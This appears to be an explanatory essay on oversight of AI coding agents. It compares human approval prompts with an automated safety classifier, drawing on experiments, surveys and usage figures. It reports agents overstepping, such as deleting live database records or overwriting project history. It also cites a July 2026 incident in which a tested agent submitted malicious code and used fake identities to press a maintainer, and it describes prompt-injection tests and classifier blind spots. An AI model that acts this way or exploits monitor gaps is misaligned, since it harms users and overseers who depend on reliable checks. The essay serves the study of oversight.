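Approval prompts often gave programmers too little information to judge what they were approving. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) found that failures of user review contributed to 105 of 290 reported problems with agents and files. In 31, the prompt had shown the command but not what it would do to the files. For example, a request to run setup.py looks routine, but approving it allows whatever code the script contains. In 80 reports, users had let the agent act without asking. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), a survey of approval designs, found that most products show a raw command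 on a single line, which gives the user less information than almost any other format.

The permission requests also came too often. For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed another 115, of whom 107 answered the questions about permission. Of those, 47.7 per cent said they read requests carefully, 33.6 per cent said they skimmed them and 20.6 per cent said they approved by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee complained that the prompts defeated the purpose of working faster, because "every 10 seconds I have to click something".

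### Planting a dangerous command

In March 2026 Anthropic reported that users approved 93 per cent of permission prompts. By August the figure was 97 per cent, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). An approval rate alone can't show whether users read the prompts, so Anthropic planted errors to find out.

The study recruited 1,053 paid testers through a research company and gave them coding work in a test environment. Partway through each session, one prompt displayed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Only the displayed text changed, so approving it could not run the dangerous command. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not for what.

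Anthropic gave the same commands to its automated check, called auto mode. In this mode, a second AI model, the classifier, reviews the agent's riskier actions in place of the user. It sees the user's messages and the agent's commands but not the agent's explanations, so those explanations can't influence its decision. A quick first pass errs on the side of blocking, and a slower second pass reconsiders anything the first pass blocked. After a block, the agent looks for a safer route or asks the user. If the classifier blocks three actions in a row, or twenty in a session, the program goes back to asking the user about each action.

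The testers stopped 13.6 per cent of the dangerous commands and the classifier stopped 89 per cent. Anthropic also reports how often the two disagreed, which is enough to fill in the whole comparison:

| | Classifier stopped it | Classifier allowed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester stopped it | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

Keeping both safeguards would have added little. Together, the testers and the classifier would have stopped 943 commands, or 89.6 per cent, only six more than the classifier alone. The testers stopped 13.6 per cent of commands overall but only 5 per cent of those the classifier missed, so the two tended to fail on the same cases.

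A rough calculation shows how much time the extra half a percentage point would take. Suppose that one command in 10,000 is dangerous and that each prompt takes five seconds. Keeping the prompts as well as the classifier would then stop one more dangerous command for every 1.75 million prompts, or about 2,400 hours of clicking. Some dangerous commands could do as much damage as losing those hours would, but most companies could use the time better.

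Testers stopped about 17 per cent of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5 per cent after 50 or more prompts. The decline looks like the expected fatigue, but shorter sessions would not have made the testers good reviewers, because even early on they approved about five dangerous commands in six. They may have arrived with the habit of clicking "yes", or failed to see what the commands would do.

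### How far the numbers can be trusted

Anthropic was studying its own product and had a commercial reason to prefer one answer. An agent that is not interrupted can work for hours, and Anthropic reports that auto mode users on its business plans complete about 25 per cent more code changes. Other vendors have similar interests. Eric Brandwine, a senior security engineer at Amazon, also argues that people who repeatedly approve agents' actions soon do it badly. Hembree (2026) points out in *Why Amazon Says Human-in-the-Loop AI Oversight Is Failing* that Amazon profits when customers run thousands of agents without a human checkpoint.

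The testers were also not working on their own code. They would have lost nothing if a command had wiped the test environment, and some may have assumed it couldn't do any real damage. Programmers protecting a year of their own work would probably look harder. But the testers knew someone was evaluating them, which usually makes people more careful. To match the classifier, programmers working on their own code would have to catch more than six times as many dangerous commands as the testers did, and ownership alone seems unlikely to make that much difference.

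A check that blocked every action would catch every danger, so a high catch rate means little unless the check also lets harmless work through. In March, Anthropic ran the classifier on 10,000 real actions by its employees' agents, and it wrongly blocked 0.4 per cent of the harmless ones. It missed 17 per cent, or about nine, of 52 real cases in which an agent had overstepped. With so few cases, the true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from one in ten to three in ten. In most of the cases it missed, the classifier identified the danger but wrongly treated the action as one the user had agreed to. A user who says "clean up the PR", for instance, is asking for a tidier code change and has not agreed to let the agent overwrite the project's history.

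Outsiders have also tested the classifier, at Anthropic's invitation. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, inserted artificial attacks into records of real coding sessions. Anthropic used some of these attacks to strengthen the classifier, which then missed 7 per cent of attacks instead of 12. Trajectory Labs hid malicious instructions in material the agent would read, and none of its 720 attempts succeeded against Claude models in auto mode. But only 0.09 per cent of attempts succeeded against Anthropic's latest models with no safeguards switched on, so the models' own resistance explains that result far more than the classifier does.

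Anthropic's evidence from real use is weaker than the evidence from its experiment. In May and June 2026 it had a model grade sessions that its safety systems had flagged, all from customers who had agreed to share their data. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for, such as deleting records from a live database, appeared in 6.3 per cent of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4 per cent of those in auto mode.

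Because flagged sessions are not a random sample, the comparison depends on how often the safety systems flag each kind of session. Suppose they flag 100 of every 100,000 manual sessions and 300 of every 100,000 auto mode sessions, perhaps because auto mode sessions run longer. Serious harm would then occur in about six manual sessions and seven auto mode sessions per 100,000, and auto mode's advantage would disappear. Users also chose their own mode, so the two groups may have had different tasks and habits.

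"Manual approval" did not always mean that a person saw every command, either. By June, almost half of terminal users of Claude Code had written a rule that let some commands run without a prompt, and many of these rules were broad enough to allow nearly anything. A quarter of interactive sessions started with all prompts switched off. Auto mode gave those users a check they had lacked. Anthropic conceded in March that someone who carefully approves every action might be worse off with the classifier, and it still recommends human review for high-stakes changes to live systems.

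An independent experiment suggests that people can do much better than 13.6 per cent under other conditions. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) asked 113 people from outside the software industry to supervise an AI assistant through a simulated day of emails, travel and purchases. Seven of the assistant's 18 actions went beyond the task, such as reading the user's private messages. People who had to approve every action blocked 59.6 per cent of these excessive actions and allowed 94 per cent of the actions the task required.

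Participants in Yan's experiment saw only 18 prompts, each describing an action in plain language. They had also just answered questions about which kinds of action they would allow, which probably put them on guard. Their result is therefore closer to what a fresh, well-informed reviewer can do than to what a programmer does in routine work. The actions also differed from Anthropic's planted commands, so the two catch rates don't measure the same ability.

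A second group in the experiment saw only the ten actions that a model had flagged as doubtful, including all seven overreaching ones. They blocked 53.9 per cent of the overreaching actions, no better than the people who saw all 18. Asking less often didn't make people more careful, at least over such a short session. A third group wrote rules in advance and did worst, mainly because they chose "ask me" for most kinds of action and then approved two-thirds of the overreaching actions they were asked about.

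### Users reject plans far more often

Claude Code can also present a plan before it changes anything. Users reject 39 per cent of these plans, compared with 3 per cent of the prompts to approve single actions. A plan describes a whole decision in ordinary language, and programmers usually have opinions about how to do their own work. A single command is only part of that decision, and its purpose may be unclear.

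This suggests that human review can continue when the question is large enough to be worth reading. But a rejected plan doesn't show that the user caught an error, because users may turn down a safe plan when they prefer another approach. Anyone who asks for a plan has also already decided to read it. Anthropic could test whether users catch errors by planting a dangerous step in some plans, as it did with the prompts.

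In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 73.9 per cent of programmers said they also look through the agent's finished changes themselves. In July 2026, an agent that the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) was testing submitted malicious code to an open-source project and used fake identities to press for approval, but a human maintainer refused the code, according to AISI's *Incident Report*. But later review can't undo a deleted database or a leaked password, so something still has to stop those actions before they happen.

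### From an option to the default

Anthropic introduced auto mode in March 2026 as an option for customers on its Team plan. In May it added individuals on the Pro plan. In June it added customers who use Claude through Amazon, Google or Microsoft (Anthropic, 2026). On 14 August auto mode became the default for new Claude Code sessions on the individual and team plans, but users who had chosen another setting could keep it.

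Anthropic gave large business customers longer so that their administrators could review the change. Its *Choose a permission mode* now describes auto mode as the starting mode in the terminal and the VS Code editor on every plan. *Claude code 新手篇 8.5* (timwei, 2026), a beginner's guide in Chinese, dates that update to 25 September, six weeks after the first change. On 22 October Anthropic announced that auto mode would become the default in most of its other Claude apps the following week, again for individuals and teams first. It promised to email business administrators before changing the default for their organisations.

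Anyone can still switch back to manual approval, and an administrator can turn auto mode off for a whole company. Some actions, such as deleting critical system folders, still trigger a prompt in auto mode.

### Why nothing held the prompt in place

One company controlled the default and could change it with a software update. It didn't have to switch at the same time as its competitors, as the southern railways did, and it didn't need approval from insurers or a court. Its customers didn't have to coordinate either, because one programmer's choice of mode doesn't affect how well another programmer's mode works.

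No law required a person to approve each command, so in the earlier cost comparison, *B* (the cost of having no human) was close to zero. A user's click might still have helped Anthropic after an accident, because the company could have pointed out that the user had approved the command, much as Tesla points to the driver's promise to pay attention. But this benefit was evidently too small to outweigh the annoyance of approving every command.

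The reviewers themselves also wanted to stop reviewing. Claude Code's customers approved its prompts themselves, and many had already found ways to avoid doing so. Nobody earned a living from these approvals, whereas firemen and radiologists earned theirs from the work that a machine might replace, and had unions and professional bodies to defend it.

Finally, Anthropic could measure the alternative quickly and safely by just changing a prompt and running the same commands through the classifier. This kind of measurement is much harder with train crews or drivers.

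A single case can't show which of these conditions mattered most. The measurement may have mattered less than it seems, because a quarter of sessions were already skipping the prompts before Anthropic published its study. The figures may mainly have made it easier to defend a change users wanted anyway. Lock-in could still develop at companies that have promised a client or an auditor that a person approves every action. Such a company would have to renegotiate that promise before using the new default, even if its programmers read none of the prompts.

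The automated classifier that replaced the human has its own risks. Tired programmers miss different things, but a blind spot in the classifier affects every customer at once, and an attacker who finds it can use it repeatedly. The classifier is also a Claude model, so it may share some of the agent's misjudgements. Anthropic makes the agent, the classifier and most of the tests, so customers have to rely on the company to report if the classifier gets worse.

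### The case for designing agents around their overseers

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, agree that people oversee agents badly, but they blame the design of the agents. An agent produces plans, commands and explanations faster than anyone can read them, and its user has to judge each step while also trying to get a job done. They argue that "oversight degrades the overseer", since the longer people work this way, the more they lose the attention and skill they need for checking.

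Mitchell and colleagues also describe how the problem could reinforce itself. Developers often train and evaluate their systems on signs of user approval. If tired users approve whatever is easy to skim, training could reward confident summaries and oversimplified plans, which would make the next version harder to oversee. They present this as a possibility and do not measure it.

The paper proposes changes to both the software and the workplace. An agent could finish a logical unit of work and only then present it for review, or ask users to record their own view before they see its recommendation. An employer could schedule breaks, rotate people between tasks, have them work regularly without AI, and assign reviews to someone who doesn't benefit from a quick approval. The employer could also plant known errors, which the paper calls canaries, and give reviewers who miss them a rest or more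 training. The paper warns that this is a form of workplace surveillance, and that managers could misuse the results to judge performance.

Mitchell and colleagues respond to the objection that people will adapt to agents, as they learned how far to trust search engines. They argue that a search engine returns results for the user to evaluate, whereas an agent acts, and the user has to follow its many-step plan as it runs. Anthropic's figures support them, since the approval rate rose between March and August and testers got worse as their sessions went on.

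Anthropic's study tested people who had almost none of this support, so it doesn't refute these proposals. Each tester saw raw commands, only one of them planted, and apparently got no feedback after missing it. The study is a good reason to drop the prompt as it was, but it can't show how much a rested programmer would catch when reviewing a whole change described in plain language.

The evidence for the remedies is also thin. Mitchell and colleagues drew them from research on other kinds of automation and did not test them on coding agents. Recording their own answer first did not help the physicians who listened to heart sounds with a failing AI. Mitchell and colleagues also acknowledge that users may dislike systems that make them rely less on AI. If a vendor added more friction to every session, more users would probably switch the safeguards off.

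The two positions overlap more than their conclusions suggest. Mitchell and colleagues accept automated checks for matters that need no judgement, and want to save people's attention for the rest. The classifier's typical mistake in March was about what the user had agreed to, which the user is the best person to answer. When unsure, a classifier could ask the user that one question in plain words. However, the participants in Yan's experiment who saw only the doubtful actions still approved nearly half of the ones that went too far.

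Employers are in a better position than vendors to try the workplace remedies. A company that would lose its own database has a reason to pay for a separate reviewer, and it can forbid its staff from turning off the safeguards. It could start with the most dangerous changes, for which Anthropic still recommends human review, and plant errors to see whether the reviewer catches any that the classifier misses.
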